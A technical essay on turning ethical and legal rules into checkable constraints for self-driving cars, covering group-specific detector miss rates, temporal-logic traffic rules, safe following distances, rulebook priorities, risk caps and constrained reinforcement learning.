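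| Version | Adults missed | Children missed | Overall | Overall target of 5% | Limit of 5% per group | Equal rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 4% | 14% | 5% | pass | fail | fail |
| Update A | 3% | 20% | 4.7% | pass | fail | fail |
| Update B | 14% | 14% | 14% | fail | fail | pass |
| Update C | 4% | 5% | 4.1% | pass | pass | pass |
| Update D | 1% | 4% | 1.3% | pass | pass | fail |

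The equal-rate rule makes a poor hard constraint because it accepts Update B, which equalizes the rates by detecting adults less well, without improving detection of children. It also rejects Update D, the safest version in the table for both groups. A per-group limit correctly rejects B and accepts D, and it prevents a developer from offsetting a failure for children with better results for adults.

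A per-group limit allows Update D to miss children four times as often as adults. If the developer could easily do better, children have a fair complaint even though the detector meets the limit. A regulator could keep the difference between groups as a warning sign, and require the developer to explain any large difference and try to reduce it. The limit should also specify the distance and lighting, because missing a child 100 metres away matters much less than missing one at the car's stopping distance.

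### Better data and slower driving

Developers can try to meet such a limit by changing the training. Wilson and colleagues' training images contained about 3.5 times as many lighter-skinned people as darker-skinned people, so ordinary training gave the larger group more influence. When they tripled the weight of errors on darker-skinned people, the score under the strict standard rose from 53.5% to 58.3% for that group and from 59.8% to 63.4% for lighter-skinned people. The gap shrank only slightly. Under an equal-rate rule, the developer would get little credit for improving both groups' scores.

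Training on more suitable data can narrow one detection gap while widening another. Khoshkdahan and colleagues gave one general-purpose detector extra training on pedestrian images. At a strict confidence threshold, the gap between people with their legs together and people in a walking pose fell from 12.6 to 6.8 points, but the gap between people seen from the side and people seen from behind grew from 7.7 to 11.5. A developer who measured only the first gap would not have known that the second had grown.

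Lowering the confidence threshold is quicker than retraining. One detector in the same study missed 51% of pedestrians when it reported only people it was very confident about, and 5.5% when it reported every guess. The gap for people with their legs together fell from 15.7 to 4.6 percentage points. But a lower threshold also causes more false alarms, and a car that brakes hard for pedestrians who aren't there endangers its passengers and the people behind it.

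Until the detector improves, the car can slow down where visibility is poor. On the dark road, a car travelling at 43 km/h instead of 58 could stop within 15 metres, soon enough for the child as well as the adult. It would only need to detect that the road was dark, or that parked cars were blocking its view of the kerb.

Another approach is to recognise vulnerable people and give them more room. *VLM-VPI* (2026) describes a controller that multiplies its safety margin by 1.4 for children and 1.2 for older people. Compared with using the same margin for everyone, this reduced the number of times the car came within two seconds of a collision from 10 to 4 for children and from 11 to 5 for older people. The law's ban on weighting people's lives need not prevent this extra care. But the controller cannot widen the margin for a child whom the detector has missed.

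The results also give some support for treating every pedestrian as if they were among the most vulnerable. When the controller used the child's factor of 1.4 for older people, older people's close encounters fell to 4. If it used 1.4 for everyone, the car would start reacting earlier to adults too.

### Testing with data the planner may not use

To check a per-group limit on how often a detector misses people, testers must know who in the test belongs to each group, such as children or wheelchair users. A company that collected no information about personal characteristics could truthfully claim that its software ignores them, but it would not know whether the software protected everyone.

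The solution is to keep the traits in the test records and out of the planner's inputs. A tester runs the detector on images without labels, then uses a separate list of traits to count the misses in each group. The developer gets the miss rate for each group without the list ever being put in the car. An independent laboratory could hold both the images and the list, which would also stop a developer from training on the test images to get a better score.

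Using traits during training, as Wilson and colleagues did, needs more care. Their weights changed how strongly the network learned from each person's image, and the finished network did not receive a skin-tone label. This is very different from having a planner give one person's life more weight than another's. Inspectors should still check that the finished car does not treat people differently because of their skin tone.

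The tests need enough people from each group. One of Li and colleagues' collections, filmed at night in European cities, included only 68 labelled children. If a detector had found all 68, and they were a random sample, a tester could be 95% confident that its true miss rate for such children was below 5%, but not if it had missed even one. Testers who want separate results for children at night, in the rain and behind parked cars need many more images than they can expect to collect by chance.

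Some traits are also hard to judge from a photograph. Li and colleagues left out disability for this reason, but called for datasets that include it. Asking volunteers about themselves is more reliable than guessing, and it lets them consent to the use of their data. A laboratory could pay wheelchair users to cross a test track in front of the car, in daylight and in the dark, moving as they normally do. Children should not have to do this, so the laboratory could use child-sized dummies for the dangerous tests and recordings from ordinary streets for the rest. Ahmed and colleagues blurred the faces in their wheelchair photographs, which protects privacy, but a tester would have to check that the blurring did not change what the detector finds.

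## Writing a right as a rule a computer can check

Once the perception software has detected a person, the planner has to check whether a path respects that person's rights. A planned path is a list of positions and speeds, several for each second of driving. Somebody has to translate words in codes of ethics, such as "sacrifice" and "reasonable", into a test that a computer can run on that list.

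### From a sentence to a test

One example is the rule that a car may not drive at people on a pavement to escape a danger on the road. A developer first chooses quantities the car can measure. The map shows where the pavement is, perception software reports where people are, and the path gives the car's outline and speed at each moment.

The developer then needs a condition. "The car's outline never overlaps the pavement" is easy to check, but it would stop the car from crossing a pavement to reach a driveway. A better condition is that a car moving over a pavement must stay at least 2 metres from every person. If somebody walks up to the car, the car can no longer meet this condition, so the developer adds that it must then stop and wait.

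The ethical rule doesn't specify a distance of 2 metres. On a busy pavement outside a station, a car that kept this distance might never reach the driveway, while one that kept only half a metre could push through the crowd. The test also omits the rule's words "to escape a danger". It rejects the path whatever the reason for it, so it is easier to check than the original rule and a little stricter.

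Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, follow a similar procedure for German motorways. They collect the relevant statutes and court decisions, restate each rule in precise, plain language, define its terms as measurable conditions, and combine these conditions into a formula. The plain-language version is particularly useful because lawyers can object to it before anyone writes code.

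### Leaving a fact out

The ban on weighting people by personal characteristics needs no threshold. A developer can simply leave the forbidden facts out of the formula that compares paths. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, do this when they estimate how badly a collision would hurt someone. Their harm model first calculates how abruptly the collision would change the speed of the person, or of the vehicle the person is in:

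change in speed = *M* / (*M* + *m*) × relative speed of the two parties,

where *m* is the mass of the person or their vehicle and *M* is the mass of whatever hits them. A curve fitted to American crash records converts this into a harm score between 0 and 1, based on the chance of a serious injury. The curve depends on where the impact occurs and differs between people in vehicles and those without protection, such as cyclists. Age and sex do not appear anywhere, and an inspector can confirm this by reading the formula.

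The calculation does include mass, however, and children weigh less than adults. If a 1,500-kilogram car hits a stationary pedestrian at 10 metres per second, the pedestrian's speed changes by 9.8 metres per second for a 25-kilogram child and 9.5 for an 80-kilogram adult. A planner that estimated each pedestrian's mass would therefore rate the child's injury as slightly worse and slightly favour steering towards the adult. The developer can prevent this by entering the same mass for every pedestrian.

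The crash records can also introduce a bias, so Geisslinger and colleagues made the impact areas symmetrical to avoid putting front-seat passengers at a disadvantage. Leaving a fact out of one formula also does not prevent the networks that supply its other inputs from using that fact.

### Duties as constraints, consequences as costs

In 2016 the engineers Chris Gerdes and Sarah Thornton pointed out that control theory already had close equivalents of two schools of ethics. A typical controller chooses the steering that minimises a cost, such as

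cost = *C*₁ × (distance from the desired path)² + *C*₂ × (change in steering angle)²,

added up over the next few seconds. Raising *C*₂ gives a smoother ride that follows the path less closely. This is how a consequentialist reasons, weighing every result against the others. A constraint instead removes some paths from consideration altogether, as a deontologist's duty does.

Gerdes and Thornton wanted to handle collisions with constraints. The alternative, weighting a collision a million times as heavily as a jerk of the steering wheel, can make the calculation unstable and produce extreme or rapidly changing commands. They suggested a ranking in which the car must avoid hitting pedestrians and cyclists first, then other vehicles, then anything else.

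The ranking refers to collisions instead of injuries because sensors can recognise a cyclist much more reliably than software can predict a broken leg. This makes the ranking practical but crude. Read literally, it would have a car hit an oncoming van with people in it at 60 km/h to avoid brushing a cyclist at 5 km/h. Gerdes and Thornton thought society might accept some poor outcomes in rare crashes in return for a clear rule. A rule that included impact speed would be almost as clear and would avoid this outcome.

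They preferred to treat traffic laws as costs, as human drivers seem to. In their simulations, a car with an obstacle in its lane stopped and stayed there when the lane boundaries were hard constraints. When crossing a boundary only added a cost, the car could go around the obstacle, using the oncoming lane if it was clear, or the shoulder. But a cost low enough to allow this may also let the car cross the line just to save time. A written exception for blocked lanes is easier to inspect than a cost.

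### Traffic rules in temporal logic

Many duties depend on when things happen. For example, a car may cross a line to pass an obstacle but must then return. Temporal logic can express such rules because it adds operators for time to "and", "or" and "not". The operator G means that a condition holds at every moment, F that it holds at some later moment, and O that it held at least once in the past.

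German law requires a driver to keep a distance that is generally large enough to stop safely even if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. Slightly abbreviated, Maierhofer and colleagues' formula for this is

G (same lane ∧ ahead ∧ ¬ recent cut-in ⇒ safe distance),

where ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not" and ⇒ means "if … then". At every moment, if another vehicle is ahead of the car in the same lane and has not just cut in, the car must be a safe distance behind it. Each term is a test on measurements. "Ahead" means that the other vehicle's rear bumper is further along the road than the car's front bumper. "Recent cut-in" is a smaller formula, which uses O to check whether the other vehicle began to cut in during the past three seconds.

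Without the exception for cut-ins, the car would break the rule as soon as someone squeezed in front of it. The researchers chose the three seconds themselves, since the statute does not specify a time.

Maierhofer and colleagues tested eight of their rules on recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles, nearly all from German motorways. Only 63% of the vehicles always kept a safe distance, 78% kept to the speed limit, and 37% obeyed all the rules. The researchers assumed a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and very hard braking, both of which shorten the required distance, so the formula was lenient for human drivers. A car that learned by imitating these drivers would follow too closely.

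The words "generally" and "large enough" are still hard to express as a formula. *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) includes a method for writing two formulas for the same German rule. One is true only if the driver has definitely complied, and the other only if the driver has definitely broken the rule. Neither is true when the law's wording leaves room for argument. A developer could design a car to satisfy the first formula, while a prosecutor would need to show that the driver's conduct satisfied the second.

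*SanDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) tested giving traffic rules to a language model in words instead of formulas. GPT-4o ranked possible manoeuvres in 800 recorded city scenes. Adding three traffic rules to its instructions made its first choice only slightly more likely to be safe, and some of the safe manoeuvres still broke traffic rules. Lin and colleagues therefore left the rules out of the instructions and used formulas to check the model's suggestions.

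### A following distance with a proof

The formula for the German rule still needs a definition of "safe distance". The best-known definition comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed at Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance and self-driving technology, and described in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). The rules interpret the legal duty to take reasonable care not to harm others, which in this case protects the people in the car ahead.

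Suppose the car ahead is travelling at speed *u* and suddenly brakes as hard as the rule assumes it can, at a rate *B*. It stops after a distance of *u*² / 2*B*. The car behind is travelling at speed *v* and needs a reaction time *t* before it brakes. In the worst case it is accelerating at a rate *a* during that time, so it covers *vt* + ½*at*² and reaches a speed of *v* + *at*. It then brakes at a rate of at least *b*, which takes up to another (*v* + *at*)² / 2*b*. The gap has to make up the difference between the two stopping distances:

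minimum gap = *vt* + ½*at*² + (*v* + *at*)² / 2*b* − *u*² / 2*B*.

If the result is negative, the minimum is zero. Now take two cars at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of up to 2 m/s², own braking of at least 4 m/s² and braking by the leader of up to 8 m/s². The follower covers 7.5 + 0.25 metres while reacting and reaches 16 metres per second. It needs another 16² / 8 = 32 metres to stop. The leader needs 15² / 16 = 14.06 metres. The minimum gap is therefore

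7.5 + 0.25 + 32 − 14.06 = 25.69 metres, or about 25.7.

Comparing the two stopping points is enough because the rule assumes that the follower brakes more gently than the leader. Once the follower is faster, it stays faster until both cars have stopped, so the gap is smallest either at the start or at the end.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend this to a whole drive. Whenever the gap falls below the minimum, the car must brake at a rate of at least *b* after its reaction time, until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Each dangerous spell begins at the minimum gap, which is just large enough for this response to prevent a collision, so the car never runs into the vehicle ahead.

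The proof is only as good as its assumptions, and the minimum gap is sensitive to them:

| Assumption changed | Minimum gap at 15 m/s |
|---|---|
| None | 25.7 m |
| Leader can brake at 10 m/s² | 28.5 m |
| Leader can stop instantly | 39.8 m |
| Reaction takes 1 second | 38.1 m |
| Own braking is at least 6 m/s² | 15.0 m |

Maierhofer and colleagues use a similar formula that leaves out acceleration during the reaction time. With their figures, the safe distance at this speed is about 5 metres. An engineer could present either 5 or 25.7 metres as faithful to the same German sentence.

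Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulation should set the parameters because they determine what drivers may assume about one another. This seems right, since a manufacturer that set its own parameters could choose whatever gap suited its customers and still advertise a mathematical proof. Even well-chosen parameters don't cover every crash. If the car in front hits a stationary lorry, it stops much faster than it could by braking, and a car following 25.7 metres behind may hit it.

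The full set of rules also covers reckless cut-ins, right of way, limited visibility and avoidable accidents. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the approach, describes it as a way to break safety down into checkable conditions more than a guide to how to drive. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) restates the rules in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, without any equations of motion. The car is obliged not to drive aggressively and permitted to drive assertively. The permission matters because a car with only obligations might never pull out into busy traffic.

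### Ranking the rules

With dozens of rules, some will conflict. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes how the self-driving company nuTonomy handled these conflicts with a rulebook. Each rule is a formula that measures how badly a path breaks it, with zero for full compliance. A speed limit might count the seconds spent above 45 km/h, so that a car that has to speed will do so as briefly as possible. The rulebook ranks the rules in a partial order, which can leave some pairs unranked.

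One path is at least as good as another if, for every rule it breaks more badly, there is a higher-ranked rule that it breaks less badly. Consider three ways of dealing with a vehicle standing partly in the lane, where 1 means that the path breaks the rule:

| Path | Do not stay blocked | Stay in lane | Keep clear of obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind the vehicle | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Squeeze past within the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 |
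| Cross the line and pass wide | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the first rule ranks above clearance and lane-keeping, and neither of those ranks above the other. Both ways of passing are then better than waiting, but neither is better than the other. If the developer ranks clearance above lane-keeping, the car passes wide. If the developer reverses that ranking, it squeezes past. Censi and colleagues got these results when they planned both paths for a test car.

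They see the freedom to leave pairs unranked as an advantage because regulators can fix the important priorities and let manufacturers settle the details. But it is not always obvious which priorities are details. If the standing vehicle has a flat tyre and its driver is kneeling beside it, the choice between lane-keeping and clearance affects that driver's safety.

Censi and colleagues also suggest learning some numbers from data, such as the minimum clearance, so that a car can adapt to local driving habits. They argue that this can never compromise safety, even if someone tampers with the data, because the safety rules rank highest. That holds only if the safety rules cover everything that matters. If the top rule only forbids hitting a cyclist and a learned number determines how closely the car may pass, a fleet could leave cyclists less room each year without breaking the top rule. To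 prevent this, a legal minimum passing distance would have to be one of the fixed rules.

Another of their experiments shows that ranking collisions by fault can make the car crash at a higher speed. According to the planner's estimate, two slow vehicles had suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, both coming towards the car, one of them on the wrong side of the road in the car's own lane. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second and could not stop in time. When all collisions counted equally, it swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more room to slow down. When avoiding collisions that would be its own fault took priority, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle on the wrong side at a higher speed. Ranking fault above severity protects people who are obeying the rules, but it also protects the manufacturer from lawsuits, so a regulator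 should ask which purpose the manufacturer intended.

In 2019 nuTonomy's software had about 15 rules, and Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for testing driving software, makes that many rules manageable by sorting them into groups and letting users rank whole groups. For an ambulance on duty, for example, users can rank progress above keeping to its own side of the road. To make a limit non-negotiable, the developer would have to lock the group that protects people so that users could not move it. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) adapts rulebooks to situations where the outcome of a path is uncertain.

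### When no path passes

If a pedestrian steps out, the car may have only two options left. It can brake in its lane and hit the pedestrian at 10 km/h, or steer into an empty parked sports car, doing €15,000 of damage but hurting nobody. Hard constraints against hitting people and objects would reject both options, leaving no feasible path.

A common solution is to replace the constraints with large penalties whenever no path satisfies them. Suppose the planner adds one point for each euro of damage and 1,000 points for each km/h of impact with a person:

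| Method | Hit the pedestrian | Hit the parked car | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 1,000 points per km/h | 10,000 | 15,000 | pedestrian |
| Penalty of 2,000 points per km/h | 20,000 | 15,000 | parked car |
| Strict priority for people | 10 km/h | 0 km/h | parked car |

The first planner hits the pedestrian to save an expensive car. If its developer had tested it only with old hatchbacks worth €8,000, it would have made the right choice in every test. Raising the penalty to 2,000 points solves this case, but not one with €25,000 of damage. Under a strict priority ordering, the price of the parked car can't affect the choice.

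Under strict ordering, the car still accepts a large loss for a tiny gain. It would steer away and do €500,000 of damage to a shop just to reduce the speed at which it hits the pedestrian from 10.4 to 10.2 km/h.

Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) combine the two methods in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*. They use the logic to measure how far a path falls short of each rule, in space and time. They then round these shortfalls to a limited number of steps and write them as the digits of a single number, with the highest-ranked rule first. In the example, damage could fill the last three digits, running from 0 to 999 thousand euros. Each step of impact speed would then count for 1,000, so no amount of damage could outweigh it. Damage of €2 million would have to count as 999, because otherwise it would carry over into the digits for impact speed.

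Halder and colleagues round mainly so that an ordinary solver can handle the problem. The usual method solves a separate problem for each rule, using the results for higher rules to limit the options for lower ones, and takes longer with every rule added. But the rounding also matters ethically. With steps of 1 km/h, impacts at 10.2 and 10.4 km/h count as equal, and the planner spares the shop. With steps of 20 km/h, it might treat an impact at 18 km/h as no worse than one at 2. A regulator that approved only the order of the rules would have missed the choice of step size.

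Sometimes a written exception works better than either method. In one of Lin and colleagues' test cases, a car approached a junction at 28 km/h, too close to the vehicle in front. To satisfy the safe-distance rule, it had to brake abruptly, which another rule forbids without a good reason. Lin and colleagues had written that rule to count an emergency stop as a good reason, so the car could stop without violating it. Such an exception only works for conflicts that somebody has foreseen.

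### Caps and shares of risk

Most driving involves small probabilities of harm, and Geisslinger and colleagues' planner is a detailed attempt to limit them. It generates many possible paths and calculates each road user's risk on each path by multiplying the probability of a collision by the harm score. It then sorts the paths into four levels of validity and chooses from the highest level available. A path whose risk exceeds a maximum drops to a lower level, so the car may take it only if no path at a higher level exists. For example, the car stays behind a cyclist if overtaking would exceed the maximum. If no valid path exists, the planner ignores comfort and travel time and considers only risk.

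The cap is therefore a hard constraint in ordinary driving but can be exceeded in an emergency. It applies to each manoeuvre separately, so it doesn't limit the total risk a person faces from the fleet's cars over a year. Geisslinger and colleagues do not propose a value for the cap. They want society to decide how much risk it will accept in exchange for mobility, and note that it already does this indirectly by setting speed limits.

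Among the valid paths, the planner minimises a weighted cost. Its risk component combines the average risk to all road users, the inequality between their risks, and the worst injury that anyone could suffer. The inequality term is meant to stop the car from loading risk onto one person, but it can backfire. Suppose only a cyclist and a passenger are at risk, the worst possible injury is the same on both paths, and the weights are equal:

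| Path | Cyclist's risk | Passenger's risk | Average | Difference | Average + difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 in a million | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| B | 5 in a million | 5 in a million | 5 | 0 | 5 |

If the paths are equally fast and comfortable, the planner chooses B, although it is more dangerous for both people. The equal-rate rule for detectors has the same flaw. The developer could fix the planner by first discarding any path that is worse for someone and better for nobody.

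Another term gives less weight to the risk to people who are responsible for the danger, for instance by breaking a traffic rule. The discount can never reach 100%, so the planner always gives their safety some weight. The term depends on conduct, not personal characteristics, but children run into the road more often than adults do, so in practice it could protect them less. Geisslinger and colleagues admit that software can't distinguish a careless pedestrian from one who is running for their life. That seems a good reason to leave the term out for pedestrians.

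In 2,000 simulated scenarios, they compared their planner with a "selfish" one, which considered only the risk to the car itself, and a standard one, which ignored risk. They looked at the 100 highest risks for each group because most of the others were close to zero. Vulnerable road users faced much lower risks under their planner than under the selfish one, while the risks to the car's passengers were similar.

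The result is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers measured success with the same risk estimates that their planner is designed to reduce. The simulated crashes are a more independent test, and in them the harm to vulnerable road users was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to the small number of crashes and to errors in the risk model. They did not test the responsibility term because the simulated road users did not react to the car.

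The Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2023) announced that it would test the software on a research vehicle in traffic. Li and Okhrin later used the same risk measure as a cost in training.

*A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) sets minimum scores for the interests of different people. While the car follows a cyclist, the software rates from 0 to 1 how well the car's driving satisfies a policymaker who wants it to stay in its lane, the cyclist, who wants space, and an impatient driver. If any score falls below its threshold, the car plans again.

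The policymaker's score falls to 0.82 when the car is one metre over the centre line. The driver's score falls to 0.37 when the car has been behind the cyclist for five seconds longer than the driver will tolerate. Both figures follow from a constant of 0.2, which Suryana and colleagues chose for their experiment and describe as adjustable. The framework usefully shows whose interest triggered a change of plan. But it protects the driver's impatience in the same way as the cyclist's safety, and ranking the interests would avoid this.

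### Rights that do not fit on a path

Some moral limits that look impossible to program can be replaced with a workable test. For example, to enforce a ban on plans that rely on striking a person, a developer can delete the person from the simulated scene and check whether the plan still achieves its purpose. Steering into cyclists to slow a car with failed brakes fails this test, but swerving away from five people towards one passes it.

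Equal treatment is harder to check because a single path cannot violate it. The temporal-logic formulas described above apply to one drive at a time, so the developer has to compare pairs of simulated drives and set a limit on how far their paths may differ. A planner choosing its next manoeuvre can't check limits on how a fleet distributes risk among groups, because that requires records of many thousands of journeys.

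Privacy rights and disabled people's right of access depend partly on judgments that can't be made from sensor data, so software can only apply what a court or legislature has already decided. Even the duty of care behind the rule on following distance changes as courts decide new cases, so a formula that matched the law when engineers wrote it may later need different numbers.

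## Training a driving system under constraints

A formula can rule out a dangerous path, but training determines which paths a learned planner proposes. A developer who wants a limit to last could therefore try to build it into the training. That requires knowing what the training rewards, which is hard to determine.

### Learning what people reward

Suppose a developer rewards a planner for short journeys and penalises it for collisions. If older pedestrians tend to step back when a car edges towards a crossing, edging towards them shortens journeys without causing collisions. Training will reinforce this behaviour, even though nobody wrote a rule about age.

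Asking people for their judgments instead of counting minutes and collisions does not solve the problem. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) criticises a proposal to base car design on answers to the Moral Machine, the online survey about whom a car should spare, because respondents may be expressing "mere personal desires and prejudices" that the cars would then reproduce.

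Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethical Decision Head*, tested what a car might learn from such judgments. They wrote 200 situations in which braking can't prevent a collision, so the software must keep straight, swerve left or swerve right. It receives each situation as 40 numbers, including the car's speed and how many pedestrians are in each direction. Two people from a college population, neither with any training in ethical theory, looked at pairs of possible responses and picked the more ethical one. A network called a reward model then learned to score responses so that

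probability of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

A response that scores one point higher than another should win 73% of the time. The driving software then trained on a reward that weighted these learned scores at 0.7 and a hand-written base reward at 0.3.

Mbrice and colleagues tested how often the software followed a simple rule, to hit as few pedestrians as possible. After training with human feedback, it followed the rule in 42.5% of the test situations. Trained without human feedback, it peaked at 90.3%. Swerving left was correct in half of the 200 situations, so software that always swerved left would have scored about 50%.

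Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the raters rewarded self-sacrifice over saving the most people, and that the software learned this preference faithfully. Their results only partly support this conclusion. The software trained on human feedback never swerved left, though it often swerved right, and no moral preference distinguishes left from right. Some of the failure was probably technical, and in the caption of one graph the researchers attribute it to a reward model that had fitted noise in the ratings. The two scores also seem to come from different measurements, because 90.3% is not a possible result on 40 test situations (36 correct answers would give 90% and 37 would give 92.5%). Two raters are also too few to show what people in general prefer, as the researchers acknowledge.

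The experiment is still a useful warning. The developers wanted software that minimised casualties but got something else, and they could tell only because they had a separate set of correct answers, which isn't available for most moral questions.

Nearly everything in this design is open to revision. New raters would change the scores, and the training updates the reward model as it goes. The base reward supposedly encodes "hard safety constraints", but it is one weighted term in a sum, which makes it a penalty. The firmest part is an optional rule that subtracts 100 points for swerving into a pedestrian. The software caps learned scores at 3 points in either direction, and keeping straight never triggers the deduction, so the rule would work as a ban. It is switched off by default. (Mbrice and colleagues call it Kantian, although such a swerve does not normally use the pedestrian as a means.)

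### Goals that society revises

*Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* (Aliman and Kester, 2019) proposed a way of writing goals for AI systems. Augmented utilitarianism scores the outcome of an action, as classical utilitarianism does, but also the action itself and the situation it started from, as judged by the people who would live with the result. The framework helps a society work out what it should currently want, rather than prescribing what is right, perhaps by letting people experience possible futures in virtual reality before they rate them. Aliman and Kester see revision as a virtue, so the society repeats the exercise as its values and its science change, and may replace even the final goal.

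Gros and three co-authors adapted the idea to cars in 2024. They proposed that members of the public suggest and rank the considerations that should guide the car, and that regulators check the results against existing law. In 2025, Gros, Kester and colleagues estimated how much weight people give to such considerations in *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*. They recruited 89 people on a Dutch university campus, and each made 24 choices between two actions by a car, with a third option of doing nothing. The descriptions covered physical and psychological harm, the victim's age and responsibility for the danger, the legality of the car's action, and environmental damage. The resulting model correctly predicted 63.8% of the choices between two actions, compared with about half for guessing.

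These are some of its weights for cases of severe injury or death, where a higher total is better:

| Feature of the outcome | Weight |
|---|---|
| Severe injury | +0.45 |
| Death | −0.70 |
| Victim aged 80 or over | 0 |
| Victim is a child | −1.30 |
| Car obeys the law | 0 |
| Car commits a severe violation, such as running a red light | −1.87 |

If two options differ only in whether the victim is a child or an 80-year-old, these weights imply that about 79% of participants would spare the child. But the car always chooses the option with the higher total, so it would spare the child every time. Gros and colleagues note that German law prohibits this kind of age preference and that participants often found it ethically problematic. The function still includes age, and the regulators in the 2024 proposal would have to remove it.

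The function does contain one strict priority. It puts no harm and minor injury in one level and severe injury and death in another, and it always ranks outcomes in the milder level higher. Within a level, it adds up the weights. Death and severe injury share a level and are only 1.15 points apart, less than the 1.87 points for a severe traffic violation. A car that followed the function literally would let somebody die to avoid running a red light, even if running it would have reduced the harm to a severe injury.

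Probably no participant would have endorsed that. Many of the weights were also strongly correlated with one another, and Gros and colleagues dropped some of them in a simplified version, so the exact numbers are not very reliable. Still, anyone can find this flaw by hand because the weights are written down.

Aliman and Kester's original framework fixes only the procedure. The 2024 version adds a legal review, and the estimated function adds the priority for avoiding severe harm. *Towards Societally Aligned Decision-Making for Automated Vehicles* (Gros, 2026) still describes the car's goals as something to refine as values change. This makes sense for questions such as how much environmental damage is acceptable. But a ban on weighting people by age has to be excluded from that refinement, or a change in public opinion could remove it.

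### A limit on expected cost

Engineers have a standard way to keep a limit separate from the system's goal. It starts from a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of a series of decisions. The model consists of the possible states of the world, the actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward.

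A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost for each step, such as the risk the car imposes on other people, and a limit *d*. Training then tries to

maximise *J*(π) subject to *D*(π) ≤ *d*,

where π is the policy, *J* is its expected total reward and *D* is its expected total cost. Nobody has to decide how many seconds of delay a millionth of risk is worth. The developer, or a regulator, states how much cost is acceptable, and the training finds the fastest driving that stays within it.

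The totals usually give later steps less weight, so later risks count less toward the limit. With a discount of 0.99 per step and ten steps a second, a risk that arises ten seconds into a scene counts 37% as much as the same risk at the start. A developer who wants every moment to count equally has to use a different total.

Most training methods can only push a single number up or down. The Lagrangian method, named after the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange, therefore combines the reward and the limit into one score,

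*J*(π) − λ × (*D*(π) − *d*),

where λ is a multiplier that is never negative. The training then repeats four steps:

1. Start with some value of λ, such as zero.
2. Train the policy for a while to raise the score.
3. Run the new policy and measure its average cost, *D*.
4. Replace λ with λ + α × (*D* − *d*), or with zero if the result is negative, and go back to step 2.

The number α sets how quickly the multiplier λ changes. When the cost is above the limit, *D* − *d* is positive, so λ rises and the next round of training penalizes risk more heavily. When the cost is below the limit, λ falls and the policy can take a little more risk to drive faster.

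Suppose a car has only two policies. Brisk driving has a reward of 10 and a cost of 0.03 per trip, and cautious driving has a reward of 8 and a cost of 0.005. The cost limit is 0.01, and α is 1,500.

| Round | λ before | Better policy | Cost | λ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | brisk | 0.03 | 30 |
| 2 | 30 | brisk | 0.03 | 60 |
| 3 | 60 | brisk | 0.03 | 90 |
| 4 | 90 | cautious | 0.005 | 82.5 |
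| 5 | 82.5 | cautious | 0.005 | 75 |
| 6 | 75 | brisk | 0.03 | 105 |

Four cautious rounds then bring λ back to 75, and the next round is brisk. The pattern repeats, with one brisk round in every five. The average cost over a cycle is (0.03 + 4 × 0.005) / 5 = 0.01, exactly the limit. A real network changes gradually instead of jumping between two styles, but it can swing back and forth similarly.

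The two policies tie when λ is 80, so the multiplier is a penalty weight that training sets automatically. This is an advantage in a system that developers keep retraining. If an update raised the reward for brisk driving from 10 to 12, a planner with a fixed weight of 90 would switch to brisk driving permanently, at three times the acceptable cost. Under the Lagrangian method, λ would climb to around 160 and the average cost would return to 0.01.

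The limit does not hold at every moment, though. In the first three rounds, the car's cost was three times the limit, because the multiplier rises only after the cost has been too high. That is harmless in simulation but unacceptable on a public road. A developer who stopped after round 6 would also release the brisk policy, so somebody has to measure the finished version before releasing it. Once the software is in the car, no multiplier operates, so if the streets are more dangerous than the training data, the cost will be higher.

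### Who bears the average

A more serious weakness is that *D* is an average. Suppose 90% of a fleet's trips carry no risk and the other 10% carry a risk of 0.1 each. The mean is

0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01,

which meets a limit of 0.01. If the risky trips all pass through one district, its residents bear all the risk, at ten times the limit, while everyone else bears none.

Training could easily produce this pattern without any bug. The method permits risk up to the limit and concentrates it where it gains the most reward. If slowing down for pedestrians loses the most time in a crowded district with narrow streets, the policy that maximizes reward will take its risks there.

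*Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) similarly criticises utilitarianism for maximising collective benefit while ignoring how that benefit is shared. The paper cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson on radiation protection, where the rules reduce total exposure but also limit each individual's dose. A similar limit for traffic is attractive but difficult to implement. A radiation worker can wear a badge that records the dose, but a fleet would have to track each pedestrian to add up that person's risk, which would seriously invade their privacy.

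Separate limits for each district need no such tracking. The developer gives each district its own cost, limit of 0.01 and multiplier, and the policy in the example fails immediately. These limits protect only the groups that somebody has listed. For example, every district could pass even if wheelchair users bore most of the risk in each one.

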